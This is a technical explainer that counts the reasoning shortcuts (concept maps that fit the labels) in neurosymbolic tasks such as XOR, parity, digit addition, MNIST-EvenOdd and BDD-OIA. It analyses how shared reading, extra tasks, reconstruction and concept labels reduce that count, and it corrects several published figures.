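If we remove (1, 1) from the training data for two-bit exclusive or, the other three vectors have two possible readings each and (1, 1) now has four, so the count is 2 · 2 · 2 · 4 = 32. The network can still read (0, 0) as (1, 1), because it can output combinations that never appeared as training inputs.

If we compare maps only on the three vectors that occur in training, the factor of four disappears and the count is 8. This count is justified because the training data can distinguish only 8 maps. Counting all 32 is also justified, because maps that agree on the training vectors can still differ on new inputs.

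A count is hard to interpret unless its source states the convention, because counts under the two conventions can move in opposite directions. With full support, exclusive or has 16 optimal maps. Removing (1, 1) raises the count to 32 under the first convention, which counts maps on all concept vectors, and lowers it to 8 under the second, which counts maps only on the vectors in the support. Marconato and colleagues use the first convention when they write in the NeurIPS paper that an incomplete support increases the number of optimal maps. Under the second, the count falls because there is one fewer vector to read. Each of the remaining three still has two possible readings, so the drop does not mean that the task has become less ambiguous.

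The choice of convention can decide whether a task appears to have shortcuts. Suppose that a network for digit addition trains only on pairs of zeros and pairs of nines. The sums 0 and 18 each come from a single pair, so the count on the support is one, and an optimal network must read all its training images correctly. The count on all hundred pairs is 100⁹⁸ = 10¹⁹⁶. Under that convention, the count exceeds one whenever the training data lacks a concept vector.

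The rsbench paper uses the first convention and includes a factor of 2^k for every missing vector of k bits. The overview also defines a reasoning shortcut as a map that differs from the intended one on any concept vector, whether or not it occurs in training. Marconato and colleagues note there that such a map can come from a model that has no faulty concepts on its training distribution but fails to generalise to new combinations. They use "shortcut predictor" only for a model that gets concepts wrong on inputs that do occur. Adding combinations to the training data can fix a failure to generalise, but under joint reading it does not help with wrong concepts on inputs that already occur.

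The factor for a supported vector depends only on the size of its own label class, so other training examples cannot reduce it. For the two sums from the beginning, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, only two maps fit when one function reads all digits. A joint network can read the 0 differently depending on its neighbour, so the pair (0, 1) has two possible readings, the pair (0, 2) has three, and 2 · 3 = 6 maps fit on the support. For the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, which share no digit, joint reading gives the same 60 maps as before.

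A similar choice arises when a model learns its rules as well as its concepts, because two solutions may then differ only in how the learned rules treat concept vectors that the network never outputs. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) report one total that counts such solutions separately and another that merges them.

### The driving dataset BDD-OIA

The largest count in the NeurIPS paper is for BDD-OIA, the real driving dataset behind the simplified example with pedestrians and red lights. It consists of dashcam frames with 21 binary concepts and four actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. Marconato and colleagues divide the concepts into three groups and apply the product formula to each.

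| Group | Concepts | Sizes of the label classes | Optimal maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and stop | 9 | neither: 1; forward: 7; stop: 280 | 1¹ · 7⁷ · 280²⁸⁰ |
| Turn left | 6 | turn: 7; no turn: 57 | 7⁷ · 57⁵⁷ |
| Turn right | 6 | turn: 7; no turn: 57 | 7⁷ · 57⁵⁷ |

Three concepts are reasons to move forward: a green light, a clear road, and traffic ahead to follow. At least one must be present, which leaves 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations. Turning left requires at least one of three enabling concepts, such as a left-turn lane, and none of three obstructing ones, such as a solid line. Again 7 combinations qualify, and the other 57 of the 64 mean "no turn". The 280 combinations for "stop" have no such simple formula, so Marconato and colleagues counted them with their implementation of the rules. The three classes in the first group have 288 members in total, out of the 512 combinations of nine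 binary concepts. The rules presumably forbid the other 224.

Multiplying the three groups gives

7⁷ · 280²⁸⁰ · (7⁷ · 57⁵⁷)² ≈ 10⁹⁰³.

The factor 280²⁸⁰ accounts for 685 of the 903 powers of ten. A vehicle can stop for many reasons, and the label does not show which applies.

Even this number is far too low for a network that reads the whole scene jointly. Multiplying the counts of the groups is correct only if the network's prediction for each group depends on that group alone. In the experiments, a single network predicted all 21 concepts from the same image features, so a left-turn lane could in principle affect whether it predicts a red light. If the groups can occur in any combination, there are 288 · 64 · 64 = 1,179,648 concept vectors. They fall into twelve classes, one for each combination of actions, and the largest class has 280 · 57 · 57 = 909,720 members. Applying the product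 formula to these classes gives a number with about 6.7 million digits.

Both figures are also based on the assumption that every permitted combination occurs in training. The training set has about 16,000 frames, so it can contain at most that many of the 1.18 million combinations.

It is also unclear whether the counting theorem applies to real dashcam images. Marconato and colleagues' overview says that BDD-OIA satisfies both assumptions, meaning that each image determines its concepts and the concepts determine the label. But the rsbench paper says BDD-OIA is the only task in its collection that its counting software does not cover, and implies that the assumptions are the reason. The figure of 10⁹⁰³ is therefore a count for the rules in an idealised setting, with unambiguous images and three separate readers, rather than for the dataset as it was used.

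## Counting when every object is read by the same function

An addition model can split its input into two images and run the same classifier on each, so that it reads a 3 the same way in either position and next to any other digit. With such a *shared reading*, a single function α on individual values describes the whole network. The concept map sends the pair (3, 4) to (α(3), α(4)), where α(3) is the reading of a 3.

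This makes the set A of possible maps far smaller. Ten digits with ten possible readings each allow 10¹⁰ functions, compared with 10²⁰⁰ maps under joint reading. The number stays at 10¹⁰ even if the model adds five digits instead of two. Every combination of digits in the training data gives an equation in the same ten unknowns. For example, a 3 and a 4 with the label 7 give α(3) + α(4) = 7. The count is the number of functions that satisfy all the equations.

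Marconato and colleagues call a network disentangled if each predicted concept depends only on the true concept in the same position, and they suggest achieving this for digits by using one network for all positions. They write that the count for disentangled networks has no compact closed form, and rely on counting software instead. There may be no such form for arbitrary rules, but a little algebra is enough to find the count for parity and for sums of two digits.

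Sharing a function across positions only makes sense if the positions hold the same kind of object and the model can tell the objects apart. In the driving task, one concept is a red light and the other a pedestrian, so they cannot share a function. Bortolotti and colleagues describe an intermediate case, a task with patterns of coloured shapes, where each shape has several attributes that a network cannot easily process separately.

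Unless stated otherwise, the counts below cover only the values that occur in training.

### Parity

There are four functions from one bit to one bit: the identity, the negation and the two constants. The constants fail for every parity task because they give all inputs the same label. The identity always fits. The negation flips each of the k input bits, and each flip changes the parity, so it fits when k is even and gets every label wrong when k is odd. The count is therefore 2 for even k and 1 for odd k.

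For three bits, Marconato and colleagues show that two training examples already force the intended map. Write ⊕ for exclusive or. Three zeros have the label 0, so

α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(0) = 0.

Two equal bits cancel, which leaves α(0) = 0. Two zeros and a one have the label 1, so after the zeros cancel, α(1) = 1.

The same approach fails for two bits. The equation α(0) ⊕ α(0) = 0 is true for any α(0), and α(0) ⊕ α(1) = 1 only requires the two readings to differ. The other two pairs of bits add no further constraints. A model trained on strings of two bits therefore cannot learn from the labels which symbol means 1, although a single string of three zeros would be enough to determine this.

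### One function for all positions or one for each

Under *separate reading*, each of the k positions has its own function α_i, whose only input is the object in that position. For parity, flipping the true bit in position i changes the label but not the readings in the other positions, so α_i(0) and α_i(1) must differ. Each function is therefore the identity or the negation. The labels are correct exactly when the number of negations is even, which holds for half of the 2^k combinations, so the count is 2^(k−1).

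| Bits | Joint reading | Separate reading | Shared reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 16 | 1 |

Sharing a function across positions makes no difference for two bits, because two separate functions must both be the identity or both be the negation. It does make a difference from three bits on, because separate functions can negate the first two bits and leave the third unchanged, which a shared function cannot do.

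The literature tends to treat the two restrictions as one. Marconato and colleagues define disentanglement so that each position can have a different function, but their argument for three-bit parity uses the same α throughout. Under their definition, the count would be 4. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues write out exclusive or with one function for both bits, yet they give the number of candidate maps as 2² · 2² = 16. This counts pairs of functions, but there are only four possible shared functions. The slip doesn't affect the optimal maps there, since both versions have the same two.

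Bortolotti and colleagues used the rsbench software to obtain counts of 24 for three-bit parity and 6 for the rule "all three bits are 1". Separate reading may also explain these counts. Under separate reading, parity has four optimal maps and the "all three" rule has only the intended one. If the network may also output its three readings in any of the 3! = 6 orders, the totals are 4 · 6 = 24 and 1 · 6 = 6.

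### Rules that only compare objects

Exclusive or is true when two bits differ, so swapping the names of 0 and 1 does not change the result. Renaming has no effect with more values either. Suppose that there are n colours, that the label records whether two objects have the same colour, and that all pairs of colours occur in training. A shared function automatically gives equal colours equal readings, so it fits the labels exactly when it also gives different colours different readings, which means it is one-to-one. There are n! such functions, which is 2 for two colours and 3,628,800 for ten.

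This applies to CLE4EVR, a task in rsbench with rendered scenes of three-dimensional objects. There are ten colours and ten shapes, and the default rule labels a scene positive if at least two objects have the same colour and the same shape. A network that calls every red object blue and every blue object red gets all labels right without attributing one object's colour to another object. This contradicts the claim by Bortolotti and colleagues that once all colours and shapes occur in training, the only remaining shortcuts attribute one object's properties to another. If one function reads the colours and another reads the shapes, 10! · 10! maps (about 1.3 × 10¹³) are optimal, even with complete training data.

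Addition is different because the label depends on the numerical values of the digits. Renaming them usually changes the sum.

### Adding two digits when all pairs occur

If the training data contain all hundred pairs of digits, the ten pairs of equal digits are enough to determine a shared function. Two images of the digit c have the sum 2c, so

α(c) + α(c) = 2c,

and α(c) = c. The count drops from 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ under joint reading to 1.

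With separate readers this argument no longer works, because the two images of c go to different functions. The labels require α₁(a) + α₂(b) = a + b for all digits a and b, which we can rearrange to

α₁(a) − a = b − α₂(b).

The left side does not depend on b and the right side does not depend on a, so both equal the same constant k. The first reader adds k to every digit and the second subtracts k. These shifts preserve every sum, but the readings must stay between 0 and 9. The first reader turns 0 into k, so k cannot be negative, and 9 into 9 + k, so k cannot be positive. Therefore k = 0, and the intended map is again the only optimal one.

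With separate readers, the map is thus unique only because the digits at the ends of the range occur in training. If only the digits 1 to 8 occur, k can be −1, 0 or 1, so three maps on those digits fit. For k = 1, the first reader reads the digits 1 to 8 as 2 to 9, and the second reads them as 0 to 7. A shared function must still read 1 to 8 correctly, because the pairs of equal digits rule out any shift.

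### A rule for any set of sums

Many test tasks deliberately leave out most pairs. For a shared function, we can still find the count without a search. Let the possible values be 0 to m, and let δ(a) be the error in the reading of a, so that

α(a) = a + δ(a).

An observed pair (a, b) requires α(a) + α(b) = a + b. Subtracting the true digits from both sides leaves

δ(a) + δ(b) = 0.

The two errors have the same size and opposite signs. It does not matter which of the digits stands on the left.

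The digits are the nodes of a graph, with an edge between two digits if they occur together in training. A digit that occurs next to itself has a loop. The error changes sign along every edge, so all digits in a connected component have errors of the same size.

- **The component contains a loop or an odd cycle.** A loop at a gives 2δ(a) = 0. An odd cycle has the same effect. With the pairs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 1, for instance, going once around changes the sign three times, so δ(1) = −δ(1). The error is 0 for one digit and hence for the whole component. All its digits have only the intended reading.
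- **The component has neither.** Its digits then fall into two groups, A and B, with every edge running between the groups. All digits in A have the error t, and all digits in B have the error −t, for some integer t.

In the second case, every choice of t gets the sums right, and only the range of the readings limits it. For the digits in A we need 0 ≤ a + t ≤ m, and for those in B we need 0 ≤ b − t ≤ m. Together, these conditions give

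max(−min A, max B − m) ≤ t ≤ min(m − max A, min B).

The number of integers in this interval is the number of possible readings for the component. Components share no equations, so the count is the product of these numbers. If we include unseen digits, each one multiplies the count by m + 1.

The earlier sums 0 + 1 and 0 + 2 have A = {0} and B = {1, 2}. With m = 9, t runs from max(0, −7) = 0 to min(9, 1) = 1, which gives the two maps found earlier. Adding the sum 1 + 3 = 4 puts the digit 3 in A, in the same component. There are still two maps, and the wrong one maps 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 0, 1 and 4. The sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 form two components with ten and six possible values of t, so there are 10 × 6 = 60 maps, as before.

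All errors in a component have the same size, so an optimal map reads either all of the component's digits correctly or none of them. Under joint reading, by contrast, a network can misread a single pair and read all the others correctly.

### When the sums determine the digits

By the same rule, a component without loops or odd cycles has only the intended reading exactly when both t = 1 and t = −1 push some digit out of the range. For t = 1 this happens if A contains m or B contains 0, and for t = −1 it happens if A contains 0 or B contains m. No digit belongs to both groups, so both conditions hold only when 0 and m are in the same group.

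Takemura and colleagues use a similar graph, without loops, for constraints of any kind. They show that a connected graph does not guarantee a unique map, and leave open which conditions would. In their counterexample, the values are 0, 1 and 2, and each reading must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit, because the values wrap around and a shift never leaves the range. With ordinary arithmetic, only (0, 1, 2) would fit. For sums of two digits under shared reading, the condition above answers their question. Every component needs a loop, an odd cycle, or 0 and m in the same group.

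Nine well-chosen pairs are therefore enough to determine all ten digits. For example, the training data could show a 5 next to each of the other nine digits. The graph is then a star with 5 in one group and both 0 and 9 in the other. Fewer than nine pairs cannot work, because a component with n digits needs at least n − 1 edges to be connected, and at least n if it also has a loop or an odd cycle. Only the component that contains both 0 and 9 can do without the extra edge.

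On the other hand, nineteen pairs can be too few even if they cover all nineteen sums. Suppose that the data contain 5 + 6 as the only pair with the sum 11, and that the other eighteen sums come from these pairs:

- 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 2, 2 + 2, 2 + 3, 3 + 3, 3 + 4 and 4 + 4
- 0 + 9, 1 + 9, 3 + 9, 4 + 9, 7 + 7, 7 + 8, 8 + 8, 8 + 9 and 9 + 9

Every digit occurs, and all digits except 5 and 6 are in a component with a loop. But 5 and 6 occur only with each other, so they can be read as any two digits that sum to 11. There are eight such pairs, so the count is 8. Bortolotti and colleagues require the training data to cover all sums and the network to process the digits separately. These conditions are too weak, because the count depends on how the observed pairs connect the digits.

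The graph also works for separate readers if each digit gets two nodes, one for the left position and one for the right. Every edge then joins a left node to a right node, so there are no loops or odd cycles, and only the ends of the range can rule out a shift. The formula for t stays the same, with the left digits of a component as A and the right digits as B. The same digit can now appear in both groups, so a component with 0 in both or 9 in both also has only the intended reading.

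Separate readers need at least eighteen pairs, twice as many as a shared one. To rule out the shift t = 1, a component must contain a 9 on the left or a 0 on the right. To rule out t = −1, it must contain a 0 on the left or a 9 on the right. There are only two nodes of each kind, so at most two components can be free of shifts, and connecting twenty nodes into two components takes at least eighteen edges. One solution with eighteen pairs a 0 on the left with each digit from 0 to 8 on the right, and a 9 on the right with each digit from 1 to 9 on the left.

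Rules with more than two digits or with weights still give linear equations for the errors, but a simple graph no longer represents them. In an example from MNMath, another rsbench task, the labels are 2c₁ + c₂ and c₃ + c₄, so the digits 2, 2, 3 and 4 give 6 and 7. Under shared reading, the first label gives 3α(2) = 6, so the network must read the 2 correctly. The second gives α(3) + α(4) = 7, which has eight solutions. One of them swaps 3 and 4, the shortcut Bortolotti and colleagues use to illustrate the task.

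### MNIST-Half

MNIST-Half is a small version of digit addition with the digits 0 to 4. Takemura and colleagues analyse it with the sums

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

The first two sums connect 0 and 1, and the loop at 0 forces the correct reading of both. The other two connect 2 with 3 and 4, without a loop or an odd cycle. With m = 4, A = {2} and B = {3, 4}, the lower limit for t is max(−2, 0) = 0 and the upper limit is min(2, 3) = 2. This leaves three maps:

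| t | Reading of 0 | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Takemura and colleagues list the same three maps. The first wrong map reads both 2 and 4 as 3, and the second reads both 1 and 3 as 1. Neither is one-to-one, so their search finds two shortcuts among all maps and none among one-to-one maps.

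The count also depends on how many possible readings the network has. If it has outputs for all ten digits, m is 9 and t can range from −2 to 3. Six maps then fit on the digits 0 to 4, although the training data are the same. For t = −2, for example, the network reads 2, 3 and 4 as 0, 5 and 6.

### MNIST-EvenOdd

MNIST-EvenOdd uses all ten digits but never shows an even digit next to an odd one. In the version by Marconato and colleagues, the training data contain 16 of the hundred possible pairs. Their appendix lists eight sums, so the 16 pairs are presumably these sums with the digits in either order:

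| Even digits | Odd digits | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 6 | 5 + 1 | 6 |
| 6 + 4 | 1 + 9 | 10 |
| 4 + 8 | 9 + 3 | 12 |
| 8 + 2 | 3 + 7 | 10 |

In this arrangement, each digit in a column also appears in the next row, except at the ends. The even digits form the chain 0, 6, 4, 8, 2, and the odd digits form the chain 5, 1, 9, 3, 7. The sums along the two chains are identical, so both give the same system of equations.

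To solve it for the even digits, let x be the reading of 0. The first sum gives α(6) = 6 − x. The second gives α(4) = 10 − (6 − x) = 4 + x, the third gives α(8) = 12 − (4 + x) = 8 − x, and the fourth gives α(2) = 10 − (8 − x) = 2 + x. Since α(0) cannot be negative, x is at least 0. Since α(4) cannot exceed 9, x is at most 5. The other three readings stay within the range for all these values, so there are six solutions:

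| Reading of 0 (or 5) | Reading of 6 (or 1) | Reading of 4 (or 9) | Reading of 8 (or 3) | Reading of 2 (or 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 7 |

The odd digits have the same six solutions. The top row is correct for the even digits and the bottom row for the odd ones. No equation connects the two chains, so an optimal map can combine any row for the even digits with any row for the odd ones, which gives 6 · 6 = 36 optimal maps.

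The graph rule gives the same result. The even digits have A = {0, 2, 4} and B = {6, 8}, so t runs from 0 to 5. The odd digits have A = {5, 7, 9} and B = {1, 3}, so t runs from −5 to 0. Of the 36 maps, one reads all ten digits correctly, ten read one chain correctly and misread every digit in the other, and the remaining 25 misread all ten.

Marconato and colleagues report 7 · 7 = 49 optimal maps instead. Their total includes the intended map, so a different convention cannot explain the gap. They start from the sum 2 + 8 = 10, allow at most ten readings for the 8, and reject three of them: 0, 1 and 3. That leaves seven. The table shows that the possible readings of 8 are 3 to 8, which makes six. Their argument goes wrong for three values:

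- **Reading 8 as 2** is impossible, because the sum 4 + 8 = 12 would require the network to read the 4 as 10. They keep this value.
- **Reading 8 as 9** is impossible too. The 4 would have to become 3, the 6 would become 7, and the 0 would become −1. They also keep this value.
- **Reading 8 as 3** is possible and gives the bottom row of the table. They reject it because they believe it contradicts the sum 0 + 6 = 6, but the network reads these digits as 5 and 1, which add up to 6.

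The solution they reject is half of the best-known shortcut for this task. In the main text of the same paper, they explain that a network can swap the meanings of the even and odd digits and still get all sums right, but only by using the bottom row for the even digits and the top row for the odd ones.

An independent enumeration supports the lower number. Takemura and colleagues used a logic solver to search for all maps other than the intended one, and found 35. When they allowed only one-to-one maps, a single shortcut remained. The four middle rows of the table each contain a repeated reading, so a one-to-one map can use only the top and bottom rows. It cannot use the same row for both chains, because an even and an odd digit would then share a reading. Using the top row for the even digits and the bottom row for the odd ones gives the intended map, and the opposite choice gives the shortcut,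 which exchanges even and odd digits.

The figure of 36 holds only if the same function reads both positions. If each position has its own function and all eight sums occur in both orders, each chain splits into two components. One has the digits from A on the left and those from B on the right, and the other has them reversed. Each of the four components has six possible shifts, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 optimal maps. For a network that reads both digits jointly, there are (7 · 9 · 7 · 9)⁴, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁴, optimal maps on the sixteen training pairs.

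## How extra tasks, concept labels and reconstruction lower the count

If a network reads both digits jointly, no amount of further addition data brings the count below 4.7 × 10⁷⁸, so a developer who wants correct concepts has to add something else to the training. Marconato and colleagues analyse three options: train the model on several tasks at once, label some of the concepts, or make the model rebuild its input from the concepts it predicts. Each option adds a term to the training objective, and each term becomes one more test in the sum:

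count = Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G) } · 1{ α passes the extra test }.

We can multiply the tests in this way because the intended map minimizes every loss term. If each term has a minimum of zero and one map brings them all to zero, then only maps that bring every term to zero minimize the total. The weights of the terms therefore do not affect the count, and the count is always at least one.

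A penalty that the intended map does not minimise doesn't fit this scheme. One example is the entropy penalty that Marconato and colleagues tried, which is smallest when the network uses every concept value equally often. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the digits 0, 2, 5 and 7 occur half as often as the other six (if the 16 training pairs are equally common), so a network that reads every digit correctly does not minimise the penalty. The shortcut that exchanges even and odd digits also gets the same penalty as the correct reading, because it replaces each digit with one that is equally common.

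### Several tasks with the same concepts

Suppose that every input has T labels, which follow from the same concepts by the label functions β₁ to β_T. Proposition 4 of the NeurIPS paper gives the test:

β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every task t and every g in supp(G).

This is the original test for a single task whose label is the list of all T labels. So under joint reading with full support, we can reuse the product formula with the combined task's label classes.

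The driving rule with a red light and a pedestrian had 27 optimal maps. The count drops if the training data also include the correct decision in an emergency, when the vehicle may pass a red light but must stop for people. The ordinary and emergency labels are then "go, go" for an empty road, "stop, go" for a red light alone, and "stop, stop" for both scenes with a pedestrian. These classes have one, one and two members, so there are 1 · 1 · 2² = 4 optimal maps. All four identify pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they indicate a red light when a pedestrian is present.

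For digit addition, the product of the two digits is a natural second label. The sum and the product determine the two digits except for their order, so each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits has two possible readings, and the count falls from 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ to 2⁹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷. If the second label is instead the left digit minus the right one, which depends on their order, the two labels determine both digits and the count falls to one.

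An extra task helps only if it separates concept vectors that had the same label before. If the first task is to predict a sum, a second task of predicting whether that sum is even doesn't help, because the sum already determines the answer. Combining several rules that only compare colours doesn't help either, because renaming the colours doesn't change the labels those rules give.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate multi-task learning with MNIST-AddMul, in which one function reads both digits and the training data contain only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sums are 1, 2 and 4. As we saw earlier, two maps produce these sums, the intended one and one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4.

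The products are 0, 0 and 3. Since α(1) · α(3) = 3, the network reads 1 and 3 either correctly or swapped. In both cases α(1) is not zero, so α(0) · α(1) = 0 implies α(0) = 0. Then α(0) · α(2) = 0 holds for any reading of the 2. Multiplication alone therefore leaves twice as many maps as there are possible readings of the 2.

With both labels, only the intended map remains, because the wrong map for addition fails on the product of 0 and 2.

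| Possible readings | Addition only | Multiplication only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 to 9 | 2 | 20 | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues report 2 maps for addition and 2 · 4 = 8 for multiplication, but these counts assume different networks. The 8 is correct if the network can output only the digits 0 to 3. The second map for addition maps the 3 to 4, so it requires a network that can also output 4. Their conclusion that the two tasks together leave only the intended map is correct in every row.

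This remedy requires finding a second task that uses the same concepts and collecting labels for it. Marconato and colleagues also consider asking an expert to tighten the original rules, which needs no new labels. They warn that tighter rules may not be able to exclude the wrong concepts without also excluding the intended ones.

### Rebuilding the input from the concepts

The second remedy needs no extra labels. The network outputs the concepts c and style variables z, and a second network, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the image from them. The penalty is large if the decoder assigns a low probability to the original image. If the first network classifies both a 3 and a 5 as a 3, the decoder lacks the information to draw the right digit.

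This argument needs A1 and a third assumption, **A3**, that the concepts depend only on the image's content and z only on its style, and that the decoder keeps the two apart in the same way. Without A3, the network could store the digit's identity in z. The decoder could then draw the right digit even if the predicted concept is wrong, so the penalty would not rule anything out.

Under A3, the penalty splits into one part for the content and one for the style. The content part is zero only if the decoder recovers g with probability 1 from the predicted concepts. It cannot do that for two different vectors with the same reading, so Proposition 6 arrives at the test

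α(g) ≠ α(g′) for all different g and g′ in supp(G).

Under joint reading with full support, each label class of an optimal map is now a permutation. The first vector in a class can go to any of |C_y| members, the second to any of the remaining |C_y| − 1, and so on. Vectors in different classes cannot collide, because their readings stay in different classes. Marconato and colleagues had already derived the resulting formula in their workshop paper:

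count = ∏_y |C_y|!

| Task (joint reading) | Labels only | Labels and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or, two bits | 16 | 4 |
| Red light and pedestrian | 27 | 6 |
| Parity, three bits | 65,536 | 576 |
| Addition of two digits | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ |

Reconstruction rules out maps that collapse a whole label class into one concept vector, because the predicted concepts must retain all the information in the true ones, though possibly under the wrong names. In the driving example, it rules out the one that maps every pedestrian to a red light, but it still allows one that swaps "only a red light" with "only a pedestrian". An ambulance using this second map would wait at red lights and drive on when someone is in the road.

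Reconstruction does not improve the measure we used for joint reading. A random optimal map reads a given vector correctly with probability 1/|C_y|, whether it is a random permutation of the class or a random function. For digit addition, a random optimal map therefore still reads 19 of the hundred pairs correctly on average, although there are about 10²⁹ times fewer maps to choose from.

If some concept vectors never occur in training, the factorials are larger than necessary. A class with s_y supported vectors contributes |C_y|! / (|C_y| − s_y)! maps on the support. For two-bit XOR without (1, 1), this gives 2 · 2 = 4 maps, compared with 8 from the labels alone.

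With a shared reading, the effect of the reconstruction penalty depends on what the decoder receives. Marconato and colleagues motivate the penalty with the sums 0 + 1 and 0 + 2, where the wrong map reads both 0 and 2 as 1, and argue that this makes the images harder to rebuild. But their test compares whole vectors, and the wrong map sends (0, 1) and (0, 2) to different vectors, (1, 0) and (1, 1). A decoder that receives both readings can therefore still determine which digits to draw. The wrong map fails only if the same decoder has to draw each digit from its own reading, or if the training data also contain the reversed pairs, since (0, 2) and (2, 0) would both become (1, 1).

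MNIST-EvenOdd has 36 optimal maps under shared reading. If one decoder draws each digit separately, no two digits may have the same reading, so only two maps remain: the intended one and one that swaps even and odd digits. If the decoder sees both readings, four maps remain. One of the two additional maps reads the odd digits correctly but reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 4, 6, 8, 2 and 4. Both 0 and 8 are read as 4, but the other reading in the pair always determines which of them was in the picture.

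### Labelling concepts directly

Concept labels are more expensive than label supervision, but they address the problem most directly. Let S be the set of concept vectors for which annotators provide labels, and I the set of labelled concepts. An extra loss penalises wrong predictions for these concepts, and by Proposition 5 the test is

α_i(g) = g_i for every g in S and every i in I.

If the labels cover every concept in every possible vector, only the identity map matches them, so the rules are no longer needed to identify the concepts.

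The interesting case is when annotators label only some of the vectors. Suppose that they label all concepts for ν_y vectors in the class C_y. Under joint reading with full support, the labelled vectors have one possible reading each, and the others have as many as before. With reconstruction, the others have to share the members of the class that the labelled vectors have not used up. The workshop paper gives both formulas:

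- **Labels and concept labels:** count = ∏_y |C_y|^(|C_y| − ν_y)
- **The same with reconstruction:** count = ∏_y (|C_y| − ν_y)!

For three-bit parity, both classes have four members. The table assumes that the annotators divide their effort as evenly as possible between the classes.

| Labelled vectors (of 8) | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 36 |
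| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Without reconstruction, all eight vectors need a label, because an unlabelled vector can go to any of the four members of its class. With reconstruction, six labels are enough if there are three in each class, since the last vector in each class can only go to the one remaining member. Labelling four vectors in one class and two in the other would leave two maps.

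The same reasoning works for any task with full support. Without reconstruction, annotators must label every vector that shares its class with another vector, but with reconstruction they can leave out one vector per class. For digit addition, they must label 98 of the 100 pairs without reconstruction and 81 with it.

Marconato and colleagues point out that the required number of labelled vectors grows linearly with the number of concept combinations. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so for the parity of 20 bits, more than a million combinations would need labels, with or without reconstruction.

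Annotators can reduce their work by labelling only part of each vector. If they label the first two bits of every three-bit string, the parity determines the third, and only one map remains. If they label only the first bit, each of the eight strings still has two possible readings, so 2⁸ = 256 maps remain.

### Labels go further when one function reads every object

When the reading is shared, a label for one digit applies wherever that digit occurs. All digits in a connected component of the earlier graph of digit pairs have reading errors of the same size, so if one is read correctly, they all are. Annotators therefore need to label one digit in each component that still allows a shift.

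MNIST-EvenOdd has two such components, the even digits and the odd digits, with six possible readings each. A label for the 4 selects the correct reading of all even digits and reduces the count from 36 to 6. A label for the 9 then selects the correct reading of the odd digits, which leaves 1. Marconato and colleagues chose these two digits for their experiments, but any even digit and any odd digit would have had the same effect.

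The same labels also suffice under separate reading, where there are four components and 1,296 optimal maps, because 4 and 9 each occur in both positions and so the labels cover all four components. Under joint reading, they fix only the eight training pairs that contain a 4 or a 9. Of the other eight pairs, four have the sum 6, with seven possible readings each, and four have the sum 10, with nine each. This leaves 7⁴ · 9⁴, or about 15.8 million, maps on the training pairs.

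When rules only compare objects, labelling one value does less to identify the others. If the network has to recognise whether two objects have the same colour, a label for red helps identify green only by ruling out red. With ten colours, annotators have to label nine.

### Choosing which concepts to label

Takemura and colleagues ask how many labels are necessary if we can choose them one at a time. The learner knows all the maps that fit the rules and may ask an annotator for the correct reading of one value, such as the digit 4. Suppose that there are k shortcuts, so that k + 1 maps fit, and that a reading can take r different values. Takemura and colleagues prove two bounds for one-to-one maps:

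- **At least ⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉ questions.** An answer divides the maps into at most r groups, so q answers can distinguish at most r^q maps. (This is a worst-case bound. A lucky answer can rule out more than its share.)
- **At most as many questions as there are disputed positions.** A position is disputed if at least two of the maps that fit give it different readings. Once the learner knows the correct reading at all of these positions, only one map is left.

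The upper bound is slightly loose. A one-to-one map uses each value only once, so after all but one of the disputed positions have been assigned, only one value remains for the last.

In the opening example, the rules α(0) + α(3) = 3 and α(1) + α(2) = 3 leave eight one-to-one maps on the digits 0 to 3, and these maps disagree on all four digits. The lower bound on the number of questions is log₄ 8 = 1.5, rounded up to 2, and two questions are enough. If the annotator confirms that the 0 is a 0, the 3 must be a 3, and asking about the 1 settles whether the network swaps 1 and 2. A learner who uses the second question on the 3 needs three questions, but never the four that Takemura and colleagues mention for unfavourable cases.

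The learner can avoid wasted questions by always asking about the position with the most distinct readings among the remaining maps. In the example, the two maps left after the first answer give the same reading for the 3, so the learner would ask about the 1 or the 2 next.

A second procedure, greedy repair, adds the correct readings to the rules. It searches for any shortcut, picks a position that the shortcut reads wrongly, fixes the correct reading there, and starts again. Every round removes at least the shortcut it found, so the procedure takes at most k rounds. In the example with four digits, it works as follows:

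1. The search finds the map that exchanges 1 and 2. The procedure adds α(1) = 1, which forces α(2) = 2. Two one-to-one maps remain: the intended one and the one that exchanges 0 and 3.
2. The search finds the second of these. The procedure adds α(0) = 0, and only the intended map is left.

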